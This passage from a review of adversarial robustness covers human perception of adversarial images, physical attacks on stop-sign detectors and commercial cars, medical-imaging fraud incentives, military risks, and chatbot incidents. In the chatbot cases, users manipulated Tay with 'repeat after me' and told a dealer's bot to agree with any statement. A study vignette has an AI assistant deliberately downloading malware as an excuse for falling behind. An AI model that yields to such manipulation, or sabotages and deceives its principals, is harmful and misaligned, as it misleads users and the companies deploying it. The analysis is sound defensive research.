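The comparison also favors people, because most robustness tests assume an attacker who knows the network's parameters, whereas people have mostly faced perturbations designed for something else. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations for people's resilience when they have time to look. Feedback connections in the brain, which the networks lacked, may make people more robust, or people may be highly vulnerable to attacks that nobody knows how to construct. In an experiment described by Veerabadran and colleagues,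 Yuan and colleagues (2020) came closer to attacking a brain directly. They trained a network to match the responses of face-selective neurons in macaques, then used it to alter images. Both monkeys and people responded as the network predicted, although the alterations were easy to see.

Veerabadran and colleagues also compared two networks with almost equal accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, scored 86.3%. A self-attention network, in which distant parts of the image can influence one another directly, scored 86.6%. When people saw perturbed images from the two networks side by side, they tended to judge the self-attention network's image more like the target. That network relied more on shape, and its perturbations contained stronger edges. This is some evidence that similarly accurate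 models can differ in how closely they match human perception. It is not conclusive, because when each network's influence on people was measured separately, the results were too close to tell apart reliably, at 52.5% for self-attention and 51.5% for convolution.

### When the picture itself has changed

A perturbation may also change what a picture shows. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that this had happened in many of the images counted as failures on CIFAR-10. They trained the network that led the RobustBench table in April 2026 and collected the 2,629 test images it got wrong under attack. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a multimodal model from OpenAI, then labelled these images.

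The three people averaged about 64%, and GPT-4 scored 44.12%. Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the images as invalid because too few of the labellers could recognise the original object. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same answer as the network instead of the original label, because the attack had made the image look like a different object. The benchmark is not justified in counting these answers as errors by the network.

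Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%, so a gap of about 17 percentage points remains. Both estimates for people assume that they would correctly label all 7,371 images that the network got right, which nobody checked. The sample was only three people, and GPT-4's answers helped decide which images were valid. The attack was designed to fool the network, so the human figures do not show how people would cope with an attack aimed at them.

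Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how far larger networks could close the gap. From hundreds of training runs, they fitted formulas for the loss, which with training images of perfect quality take the form

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols on the right are constants. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow, but E does not. Converted into accuracy, this implies a ceiling near 90%, close to the first estimate for people. Reaching the human level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. The two ceilings may coincide because both reflect invalid images. But the formula extrapolates far beyond any network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained, so the match could also be luck.

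The invalid images also have a more encouraging interpretation. Bartoldson and colleagues cite Gaziv and colleagues (2023), who found that perturbations designed to attack a robust network fool people more easily than those designed to attack a less robust one. To change a robust network's answer, an attacker apparently has to change something that people also use, which is what supporters of adversarial training would hope to see.

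If small perturbations can change what a picture shows, however, a model can also be too stable. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied this problem, called excessive invariance, in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. For example, a short extra stroke can turn a handwritten 1 into a 7. If a certificate guarantees that the model's answer of "1" won't change under perturbations of that size, it also guarantees that the model will misread the 7 as a 1.

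Tramèr and colleagues found such perturbations for leading adversarially trained and certified models. Human labellers assigned the altered images to a new class, while the models' predictions did not change. They report that defences against ordinary adversarial examples make models worse at handling these perturbations. They attribute the excessive invariance to features in standard datasets that predict the label but are too robust. The tennis ball would be an extreme case, since it predicts "dog" but stays in the picture if someone replaces the dog with a cat.

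Mangal and colleagues' proof that certificates give a lower bound on a model's accuracy assumes that excessive invariance cannot arise. It requires that natural inputs from different classes are at least 2ε apart, where ε is the perturbation limit, and that no permitted perturbation of a natural input changes its true label. The invalid images suggest that the second condition fails for about 7% of CIFAR-10 test images at the usual limit of 8/255. A model that agreed with people would change its answer on many of those images and score lower on the benchmark as a result.

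### Whether users can predict failures

A model's disagreement with people matters most to users if it leaves them unable to tell when to rely on the model. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) challenges the idea that a model's errors are incomprehensible. Participants could predict how machines would label many kinds of adversarial image, including handwritten digits, photographs of ordinary objects and patterns that resemble television static. If people can predict these labels, the models may have more in common with people than their errors suggest.

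Dujmović and colleagues dispute this result in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020). They found the agreement was weak and varied greatly from person to person and image to image. Much of it seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour, helped by the short list of possible answers. In five further experiments, they varied the images, the available answers, the attack and the model's training data. Once they controlled for these factors, agreement fell almost to chance.

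Even if Zhou and Firestone are right, people who can guess a model's label may still not know when to rely on the model. An ordinary photograph gives users no warning that the model is about to fail. To test whether robustness helps, researchers could give people a robust model and an ordinary one of similar accuracy, and count how often they accept each model's correct answers and reject its wrong ones. None of the perception experiments by Elsayed, Veerabadran, Bartoldson and their colleagues measured this. Mangal and colleagues link conceptual soundness to trust, but they support this link with a thought experiment. More readable gradients might help users spot errors, but they might also make wrong answers more persuasive.

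Deployers could use robustness to warn users more directly. Mangal and colleagues describe systems that check each answer as the model gives it, and withhold it or call in a person if they cannot certify that no small perturbation would change it. They also cite Calinescu and colleagues (2022), who found that models trained for robustness tend to be more accurate on inputs where their answers are stable. A stable answer can still be wrong, as the tennis ball shows, and withholding unstable answers would discard some that are right. If the deployer of the certified CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench table withheld every answer without a certificate, users would lose more than a quarter of the model's correct answers.

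## The case from safety-critical use

A spam filter's mistake usually wastes a few seconds of someone's time, but a model that misses a stop sign or a tumour, or aims a missile at the wrong target, can kill someone. When errors differ this much in severity, a deployer learns little from counting them.

Suppose a model makes 10,000 decisions a day. One in 100 is a minor error that costs $10, and one in a million is a disaster that costs $10 million. The minor errors cost $1,000 a day. The disaster happens about once in 100 days, so it costs $100,000 a day on average, a hundred times as much as the minor errors. Preventing it would raise the model's accuracy from 98.9999% to 99%, a change too small for an ordinary accuracy test to detect.

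Some harms are also irreversible. A spam filter's operator can block a new message after the first few thousand copies, and a bank can refund a fraud victim. But the first successful attack on a car may kill somebody, and no later update can reverse that, so more of the protection has to be in place before deployment.

Engineers have long dealt with rare disasters by estimating how often each part fails and adding backups until the whole system fails rarely enough. An attacker makes those estimates unreliable, because a model's miss rate on ordinary road signs is a poor guide to its miss rate on altered ones. An altered sign also stays in place, so it can affect every car that passes. If 200 cars with the same model pass a sign each day, a random miss rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce one miss every five days on average, but an alteration that always works would produce 200 misses a day.

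### Why a second detector may not help

Suppose a car has two detectors, models that find and label the objects in a camera image, and each misses 1 stop sign in 1,000. The chance that both miss the same sign is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed).

If two detectors each miss 1 in 1,000 signs and fail independently, both will miss the same sign one time in a million. Suppose someone alters a sign so that the first detector always misses it and the second misses it 40% of the time. Both detectors then miss 40% of the attacked signs, which is 400,000 times their joint miss rate on ordinary signs.

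If attackers have altered a share q of all signs, the overall rate at which both detectors miss is

(1 − q) × 0.000001 + q × 0.4.

The two terms are equal when q is about 1 in 400,000. If attacks are more common than that, they account for most of the signs that both detectors miss.

Assuming that components fail independently is optimistic even without an attacker. Low sun can dazzle two cameras at once, and two detectors trained on the same photographs may miss the same objects. An attacker can also look for shared weaknesses, for instance by optimising one perturbation against several models, as Elsayed and colleagues did with ten.

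The 40% figure is close to a published result. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) designed a poster that makes a stop sign "disappear" for the YOLO v2 detector. Outdoors, it worked in 72.5% of video frames. The same poster fooled Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different design, in 40.2% of outdoor frames, although they had not used that detector to make it. From these separate rates, we can only say that if both detectors processed the same frames, both would miss the sign in between 12.7% and 40.2% of them.

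However, a car captures many frames of a sign as it approaches, which gives it another kind of redundancy. Much of the argument about altered stop signs has been over whether an attack can work across those frames.

### The stop-sign debate

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) concluded that a car approaching an adversarially altered stop sign would read most frames correctly and usually make the right decision. They perturbed 100 photographs of stop signs to fool an earlier version of YOLO, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, equivalent to a few metres from a full-size sign. At 0.5 metres, the strongest of their three attacks cut the detection rate from 65% to 29%. At 1.5 metres, the same attack had almost no effect, with detection rates of 27% for the altered prints and 28% for unaltered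 ones.

Lu and colleagues' figures support a narrower claim. At 1.5 metres the detector missed 72% of the unaltered prints, so a car that relied on it would have had trouble with ordinary signs too. Greater distance did not always weaken the attacks either. In a parallel test with perturbations made against a sign classifier, one attack was much more effective at 1.5 metres than at 0.5. None of the attacks was designed to survive a change of viewpoint, and the paper asked whether anyone could build one that would.

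In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues used black and white stickers that resembled graffiti to make classifiers misread a stop sign. To design the stickers, they optimised a single alteration against many images of a sign, taken from different distances and angles, and kept it within the sign's surface. In a stationary test, their classifier read the stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit at all 15 combinations of distance and angle. From a moving car, it made the same mistake in 84.8% of the sampled frames. A second classifier, with its own set of stickers, read the sign as a speed limit of 80 in 80% of the stationary images and 87.5% of those taken from a moving car.

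Part of this experiment took place on a road, but in most important ways it was a laboratory result. Eykholt and colleagues built the classifiers themselves and attacked them with full knowledge of their parameters. They drove at no more than 20 mph and cropped each image by hand so that it showed little except the sign. When they cropped the images more or less at random, the two classifiers gave the attacker's chosen answer only 70% and 60% of the time, though they were still wrong 90% and 100% of the time.

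Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) made the cropping the main point of their reply, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the pictures and videos of the altered signs, and both detected them about as well as real stop signs. A car's camera records a whole scene, so a detector has to find the sign before it can label it, and the box it draws around the sign is never exact. The pattern therefore reaches the labelling step shifted and rescaled, slightly differently each time. Cropping by hand removes most of that variation. On this view, an attack on a classifier that is only given neatly cropped signs is no particular threat to a car. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown that detectors could be fooled this way, not that detectors were immune.

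Two months later, in December, three of the same researchers contradicted that position in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017), which presented a pattern that fooled both detectors. They printed altered stop signs, fixed them to a real one and filmed them while driving past. With their most heavily altered bright sign against a background of trees, Faster R-CNN detected the sign in 1 of 35 frames, compared with 29 of 35 for an ordinary sign nearby. YOLO, which they had not used to make the pattern, detected it in 4 of 35. Both detectors therefore missed the sign in at least 30 of the same 35 frames, which would be extremely unlikely if they were failing independently at their ordinary rates.

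The same sign was much less effective when seen against the sky. Faster R-CNN detected it there in 22 of 24 frames at close range, where a car has its last chance to brake. Less extreme patterns fooled the detectors only occasionally once printed, and patterns confined to a small part of the sign mostly failed. The later poster and stickers by Eykholt and colleagues overcame some of these limits. The stickers covered only part of a real sign but still hid it from YOLO v2 in 63.5% of outdoor frames, at distances of up to 30 feet. Eykholt and colleagues left open whether the attack would work on moving vehicles.

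By 2018, the two groups disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest. Both had fooled standard detectors with physical signs, and both had needed changes that anyone could see. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025), a survey of the field, still introduces the risk as perturbations that human eyes cannot perceive. This is misleading for road signs, because a camera may not register such a faint change. The stickers work as an attack because people see them but ignore them as graffiti.

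### Tests on commercial cars

All of these experiments used models that anyone could download or that the researchers had built. A manufacturer's system is harder to attack because its design is secret and the detector is only one part of it. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), an early study of an attack on such a system, reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving conditions, even though the attackers had no access to the model's parameters. The result covers only one system, so it does not show how many others are vulnerable.

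Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from leading brands in the United States. They rebuilt three published attacks that hide a sign, including the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues. They made a version of each attack against each of two public detectors, then tried all six on the cars' five sign-reading functions, giving 30 combinations. They ran each combination three times, at 5 mph on the roof of a car park in bright sun, and counted a success if the car failed to show the driver a sign it should have shown.

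Of the 30 combinations, 28 never worked and two worked every time, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred between academic models. Those rates also poorly predicted which attacks would work. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while the method of Eykholt and colleagues, which had the lowest at 18.9%, produced one of the two successes.

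The average understates the danger to drivers of the most vulnerable car. Both successes were against the stop-sign function of a single model, which Wang and colleagues call C2 to protect its manufacturer. Someone who tried all six versions of the attack on that car would find two that worked in every run, even though the same stickers fail on other cars.

Wang and colleagues also found what they call spatial memorisation, in which a car stores a sign and its position until it has passed that position, however long that takes. Earlier researchers had not allowed for this. The team showed a sign to a stationary car for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there.

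Memory of this kind makes a real sign harder to hide and a false sign easier to plant. Suppose a car has n chances to detect a sign, and an attack succeeds at each one with probability p, independently of the others. To hide a real sign, the attack must succeed every time, with probability pⁿ. To plant a false one, it needs to succeed only once, with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With n = 5 and p = 0.5, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and planting 97% of the time. Consecutive frames look alike, so successes and failures tend to come in runs, and the real gap may be smaller. Still, when Wang and colleagues took memory into account, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from a published 50% to 90%, roughly, to 6.6% or less, even with full access to the model.

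They suggest that memory may be a major reason the attacks did so badly on commercial cars, but their own results give this little support.

| Car | Sign | Remembers a hidden sign | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | No | 0 of 6 |
| C2 | Stop | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| C2 | 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C3 | 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

The attacks failed on every car but one. That car had memory, and the only car without memory resisted every attack. There are too few cars to rule out memory as the reason the attacks failed, but a simpler explanation is that the attacks transferred poorly to detectors they were not designed for.

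The tests are also weaker evidence about the market than Wang and colleagues suggest. They estimate that the results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts all the sales of five brands, but for four of those brands they tested only one model. It therefore assumes that every car a brand sells behaves like the one they borrowed. A missing icon on a dashboard also does not show that a car would drive through a junction. In a car with only driver assistance, the driver can still see the sign.

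### Knocking the sign over

Gilmer and colleagues doubt that anyone who wants to cause a crash would use an adversarial sign. Designing one takes expertise, and it may not work on the target car. Anyone can knock a sign over or put a bag over it, which works against every model in any light and from any angle. Even without an attacker, a self-driving car has to cope with signs that have blown down, junctions that lack a sign they should have, and pedestrians wearing T-shirts with road signs printed on them.

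An attacker might still prefer stickers. Human drivers and road crews notice a sign on the ground, but a sign with what looks like ordinary graffiti could stay up for months and mislead only machines. Gilmer and colleagues accept that subtlety strengthens some attacks. But this matters less than it seems, because the remedy is much the same. A car that can cross a junction safely when the stop sign is missing can also do so when stickers hide the sign from its detector.

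This changes what a manufacturer should make robust. The second detector in the earlier example failed because it relied on the same evidence as the first. A map of stop sign locations doesn't depend on what a sign looks like today, and neither does a system that detects crossing traffic with radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Wang and colleagues cite attacks on both sensors, but an attacker would need a different attack for each, and all of them would have to work at the same moment. False signs need a separate check, such as whether a stop sign makes sense in the middle of a motorway.

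Gilmer and colleagues also question whether a classifier would be better if it resisted tiny perturbations but misread more ordinary signs. Those extra errors could be fatal in driving, and cars pass ordinary signs all the time.

The evidence for attacks on cars comes from researchers who altered their own signs. Their results are strong in the laboratory but inconsistent on commercial systems. Neither Eykholt's group nor Wang's reports a crash that someone caused this way. Lack of motive may prevent such attacks as much as difficulty does, since a vandal gains little from either method.

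### Who gains from a misread scan

Finlayson and colleagues (2019) argued that the American healthcare system gives people both reasons and opportunities to attack medical models. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of attacks in ophthalmology, summarises their example from eye care. Official guidelines require coverage of certain procedures if a patient meets set criteria. If a model decides whether an image meets those criteria, anyone who earns money from the procedure has a reason to influence the model. *Rebirth of Distributed AI*, a review of research on digital health, makes a similar point about insurers, which it expects to use deep learning to decide reimbursement claims worth billions of dollars.

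A clinic or a patient might want a scan to look worse so that the insurer pays for treatment, while a dishonest insurer might want it to look better. Drug companies could also have an interest in how scans are read, because medical imaging plays a part in the approval of new drugs.

Attacks on medical images also avoid some obstacles that protected the stop sign. Hospitals take the images under highly standardised conditions, so an attack does not have to survive changes in light or position. Someone who submits a digital file can alter its pixels directly. Many of the best published models share the same basic architecture, so an attack built on one should transfer more easily to another. Experts also often disagree about borderline scans, so they may struggle to tell whether a model's surprising answer is wrong, let alone whether somebody caused it.

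The objection about knocking the sign over also applies here, because a dishonest clinic could submit another patient's scan or exaggerate the symptoms in the written record. Unlike these frauds, a subtle perturbation leaves a scan that belongs to the right patient and looks normal to an auditor. However, a doctor who looks at the scan will still read it correctly, so the attack is dangerous mainly where nobody looks at the scans. Insurers buy automated claims systems largely to reduce this kind of human review.

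Much of this harm would be financial, so the medical case is partly a version of the argument about gatekeepers. It becomes a matter of safety when a false reading leads to an unnecessary operation or hides a disease that needs treatment.

The evidence that someone could defraud an insurer with altered medical scans comes from the laboratory. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019) cites two earlier studies of attacks on medical image models, by Finlayson and colleagues and by Paschali and colleagues, and treats the first as confirmation that such models are vulnerable. It then examines how easily a defender could detect the altered images, which matters to insurers because they could screen claims before a model processes them. But the vulnerability of research models does not show that anyone has committed this kind of fraud, and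 the idea that insurers will let models decide claims is a prediction.

The documented failures of medical models mostly need no attacker. Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues (2022), in *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine*, list several:

- A model for diagnosing hip fractures relied mainly on facts about the patient and the hospital's procedures, almost regardless of what the X-ray showed.
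- A pneumonia detector worked poorly on chest X-rays from hospitals other than the one that had supplied its training images.
- Surgeons' ink marks on the skin influenced a model that was supposed to recognise melanoma.

Adversarial testing would help with some of these failures but not others. An ink mark changes the picture without changing the mole, so it acts as an unintended perturbation. A developer who searched for the most misleading mark would have found the problem before it affected a patient. The usual test with small pixel changes might have missed it, because an ink mark is large and easy to see. Perturbing the X-ray would reveal little about the hip-fracture model, which hardly used the X-ray. Petersen and colleagues note that the law already requires medical models to be robust, though how robust is often uncertain. Failures like these seem a more urgent reason to make models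 robust than the legal requirement.

### When an attack looks like a malfunction

Military systems face opponents with large budgets and an obvious motive, so the doubts about stop signs and scans carry less weight, but there is less public evidence. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), produced by its European arm for the British foreign ministry, analyses five scenarios involving attacks on AI systems in the armed forces and critical national infrastructure. Its findings are therefore expert judgements about what could happen, and are not based on tests of military equipment or known attacks.

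An AI system can weaken a country's defences even if no one attacks it, because deterrence depends on what an opponent believes. If the opponent thinks it could blind a targeting system or feed it false data, it may be less afraid of the forces that rely on that system, and allies may trust those forces less. This is why RAND refers to "perceived" vulnerability. A state would struggle to correct this perception, because tests can't rule out a better attack, and publishing the details might help an opponent design one.

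RAND also warns that people may be unable to tell an attack from an ordinary malfunction. Models fail in strange ways without any help, so a failure in the middle of a crisis is ambiguous. Let a be the probability that an opponent is attacking the system, s the probability that an attack makes it fail, and m the probability that it fails by itself. After a failure, the probability that there was an attack is approximately

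a·s / (a·s + (1 − a)·m).

Suppose commanders think there is a 10% chance of an attack, that an attack would succeed half the time, and that the system fails by itself 5% of the time. A failure then raises the probability of an attack to 53%, which is an uncomfortable basis for deciding whether to retaliate. If engineers cut the rate of ordinary malfunctions to 0.5%, the probability of an attack given a failure would be 92%. If they instead made the system robust, so that attacks succeeded only 5% of the time, failures would be rarer and only 10% of them would come from attacks, so commanders who still assumed that a failure meant an attack would usually be wrong.

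Even commanders who are sure an attack took place may not know who was behind it. RAND expects the tools to spread to non-state groups, which would add more suspects. It also judges that adversarial attacks may shift the balance from defence towards offence, which would give each side more reason to strike early.

The most serious risk in the study involves nuclear weapons. Some states use the same command, control and communications systems for conventional and nuclear forces. An attack on an AI system meant to disrupt conventional forces might accidentally disable part of the nuclear system, and the state under attack could mistake this for the start of a nuclear attack. This is the extreme case of a rare error whose harm outweighs that of all the others, and nobody can estimate its probability from past data.

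RAND advises governments to make these systems more robust but not to treat this as only a technical problem. It recommends that they share information about incidents with allies, review significant attacks, agree on red lines, and keep channels open to competitors so that one side can ask the other about a suspicious failure before responding. It also recommends recovery plans and fallback options. Like a second detector, a fallback protects only against attacks that don't reach it too. Operators must also notice in time that they need it, which is hard when a successful attack looks like normal operation.

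## The case from reputation and law

Most deployers whose models are manipulated stand to lose mainly money and goodwill, since their models don't control missiles or cars. The trouble usually starts when a user gets a chatbot to write something offensive or absurd and posts a screenshot. The deployer may then withdraw the product, customers may leave, and people who acted on a wrong answer may sue.

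A prankster trying to embarrass a company needs only one failure and wants everybody to see it, unlike a spammer, who hopes nobody notices that the company's spam filter has failed because the defender would then fix it.

### Four public failures

In March 2016, Microsoft launched an experimental chatbot called Tay on Twitter and two messaging apps. In less than a day, it was posting praise of Hitler. According to CNN (2016), users had found that Tay would post whatever they wrote if they told it to "repeat after me". Others tricked it into agreeing with hateful statements. Microsoft called the episode a coordinated attack. Tay also learned from its conversations, and an account in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, describes how it began to produce abuse unprompted. For example, it mentioned Hitler when a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais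 was an atheist.

A more robust model would have prevented only part of this. The tricks that made Tay agree with hateful statements were evasion attacks in the broad sense. But the repeat function worked as designed, so a more robust model would have repeated the same words. The unprompted abuse came from what users had taught the bot. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) therefore describes Tay as a case of poisoning. Microsoft could have avoided much of the damage by removing the repeat function and reviewing conversations before Tay learned from them.

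Raff and colleagues pair Tay with the Google image classifier that labelled two African Americans as gorillas, and attribute both failures to people trying to confuse the system or find its flaws. That doesn't fit the Google case, which was an ordinary but very damaging error that a user came across in his own photographs.

The chatbot of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, is a better example for supporters of robustness. Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) traces the episode to a software engineer who noticed that the chatbot ran on ChatGPT and got it to write a computer program. His screenshots spread, and other people joined in. One of them, according to the AI Incident Database's *Chevrolet of Watsonville*, told the chatbot to agree with any statement. It then accepted $1 for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe and called this "a legally binding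 offer". Fullpath, which supplied the chatbot, shut it down on that dealer's site. About a day after the first reports, a journalist who tried Fullpath's chatbot for The Autopian's *Chevy Dealer's AI Chatbot Allegedly Recommended Fords, Gave Free Access To ChatGPT* found it largely locked down.

Fullpath's chief executive pointed out that most of the pranks had failed. People had tried for hours, and the logs, some of which Business Insider reviewed, showed that the chatbot often refused and insisted on talking about cars. But nobody shares a screenshot of a refusal. Suppose that each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing something embarrassing, and that pranksters make 3,000 independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is

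1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 95%.

To bring this below 5%, the developer would have to reduce the success rate to about 1 in 60,000 attempts. A deployer who wants robustness to protect its reputation therefore needs far more of it than one who only wants to block most attacks. Other ways of protecting the chatbot could be much simpler. Fullpath noticed the pranks through an automatic alert about unusual traffic, and a chatbot with no power to sell cars can't lose much money on a sale.

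Air Canada's chatbot failed without being attacked. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked it about bereavement fares. It said customers could apply for the reduced fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, but it linked to an Air Canada page that ruled out claims made after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36, applied within a week and got no refund. In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

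Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, though people often cite this as a case of a language model inventing an answer. Moffatt had asked an honest question, so resistance to hostile inputs would have made no difference for any type of chatbot. Air Canada needed to check the chatbot's answers against its own policy.

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. In its apology, xAI blamed a software change, active for 16 hours, that had made Grok likely to echo extremist views in users' posts. Musk said Grok had also been too eager to please users and too easy to manipulate. A model that resisted such posts might have behaved better despite the change, but xAI could also fix the immediate problem by removing the faulty code. Two days after the apology, the US Department of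 Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. The scandal did not stop the contract, though the two sides had presumably negotiated it earlier.

| Case | Cause | Known consequence for the company | Would a model more robust to manipulated inputs have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Users exploited a repeat function, tricked the bot and taught it abuse | Apology; product withdrawn | Partly |
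| Chevrolet dealer, 2023 | Users talked the bot out of its purpose | Publicity; bot removed from the dealer's site | Yes |
| Air Canada, ruling of 2024 | Ordinary error | C$812.02; publicity | No |
| Grok, 2025 | A software change made the bot echo users' posts | Publicity; apology | Partly |

A handful of famous cases can't show how often attackers are to blame for failures, because manipulation is probably more common among the known cases than among all failures. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) warns that collections of reported incidents suffer from reporting bias, and one of the three main collections counts an event as an incident only if it "becomes public". Pranksters publish their successes, but a customer who receives a wrong answer about a refund may never find out, and the company has no reason to announce it.

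### What incidents cost

The C$812.02 is the only exact loss in these four cases. To estimate the larger cost of bad publicity, researchers mostly use event studies, which compare a company's share price after an incident with what the market would have led investors to expect. The difference on a given day is the abnormal return,

R − (α + βM),

where R is the return on the company's shares, M is the return on the whole market, and α and β describe how the shares moved with the market before the incident. Researchers add up the abnormal returns over a few days and average the totals across many incidents.

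Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, applied this method to 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the failures reduced the companies' value. Small companies lost proportionately more than large ones, and recent failures did more damage than older ones. Failures of accuracy had the largest effect, followed by safety, privacy and fairness. These categories don't show whether an attacker caused the failure, so the result supports preventing failures in general. It may count against some robust models, since adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

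Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024) report a much larger average short-term loss, 21.04%, in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, but their sample was five American companies. In a sample that small, one company's collapse can account for most of the average. If four companies lost 5% each and the fifth lost 85%, the mean would be 21%.

Even results from large samples can be misleading. Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues studied news of hacks, data breaches and similar events between 2012 and 2022 in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*. Researchers have studied such events for much longer than AI incidents specifically. Share prices fell by an average of about 0.89%, which was highly significant under the usual statistical test. The fall was no longer significant once they accounted for incidents making share prices more volatile and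 for the tendency of affected companies' shares to move together.

The second complication matters more than it might seem. Suppose that a study covers 120 incidents and that a typical share's abnormal return over three days has a standard deviation of 3.5%. If the incidents are independent, the average has a standard error of 3.5%/√120, or 0.32%, so a fall of 0.9% is almost three standard errors from zero. If each pair of returns has a correlation of just 0.05, the standard error rises to

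0.32% × √(1 + 119 × 0.05) ≈ 0.84%,

and the same fall could easily be chance. Companies that use AI heavily may well have correlated share prices, so studies of AI incidents need the same correction.

Some kinds of cyber incident did have a clear cost. Data breaches reduced share prices by an average of 1.3%, or $1.9 billion, and companies in the health sector lost 5.2%. If investors treat a leak through a model like any other leak, a deployer whose manipulated model reveals patients' records has more to fear than one whose chatbot is rude to a user.

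Investors may also react to a risk before anything goes wrong. *The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) examined share prices around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which it treats as when investors noticed the dangers of AI as well as its promise. The study sorted American companies outside the technology sector by their environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings. Over about two weeks, the worst-rated fifth had abnormal returns of −2.9% and the best-rated fifth about +1.0%. The link between ratings and returns was stronger for companies with more exposure to AI, and it came mainly from the social part of the rating, especially data privacy and security.

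Ceccarelli and Wang explain this with a model in which a company's chance of a damaging AI incident is

p = p₀ + ηz(1 − s)²,

where z is how much it uses AI and s is how well it manages social risks, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant p₀ is the risk that remains without AI, and η sets how strongly AI adds to it. Because of the square, improving s from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers p by 0.28ηz, but improving it from 0.7 to 0.9 lowers p by only 0.08ηz. The share prices fit this pattern, since the worst-rated fifth did 2.3 percentage points worse than the middle fifth and the differences among better-rated companies were small. Options that pay out after a large fall also became relatively more expensive for poorly rated companies, while analysts left their earnings forecasts alone. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors wanted more compensation for the risk of a disaster and had not lowered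 their expectations of ordinary profits.

However, an ESG rating is weak evidence of whether a model withstands attack. A company with excellent privacy policies can still have a chatbot that anyone can manipulate. The results suggest that investors care how companies manage AI risks, but they don't show how much investors value adversarial robustness.

Executives report modest losses from AI risks. EY, a consultancy that sells advice on managing AI, surveyed 975 people who oversee AI at companies with annual sales above $1 billion. Most of the companies had lost some money through AI risks, but they mentioned reputational damage and legal problems less often than other harms, according to The Star's *Most companies suffer some risk-related financial loss deploying AI, EY survey shows* (2025). EY put the combined losses at $4.4 billion. That averages about $4.5 million across all 975 companies,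 less than half a percent of a year's sales even for the smallest.

### How customers react

In eight experiments, Srinivasan and Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, found that people reacted less negatively to a brand when an algorithm had made a harmful error than when a person had. Participants saw the algorithm as less able to form intentions, so they held it less responsible. Reactions were harsher if the algorithm seemed human, used machine learning, interacted with customers or made subjective judgements. A chatbot with a name and a friendly manner may meet all four conditions, so its errors would probably draw harsher reactions than those of a pricing formula.

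The type of error matters too. Participants in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of how chatbots should apologise, said that invented answers were the error most likely to make them stop using a chatbot. However, people do not always act on such intentions, and chatbots readily invent answers without an attacker. Many participants also distinguished between the code, the programmer and the company when assigning responsibility.

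Part of the reputational damage from an incident may fall on other companies. In two experiments reported in *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), about 1,400 people read about an assistant at work. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. Participants who read that the assistant was an AI thought worse of AIs in general, whereas those who read that it was a named human did not think worse of people in general. If real incidents have the same effect, a deployer that considers only its own reputation will spend too little on preventing them. But the AI in the story acted deliberately, and people might judge an AI differently if they knew that a prankster had manipulated it.

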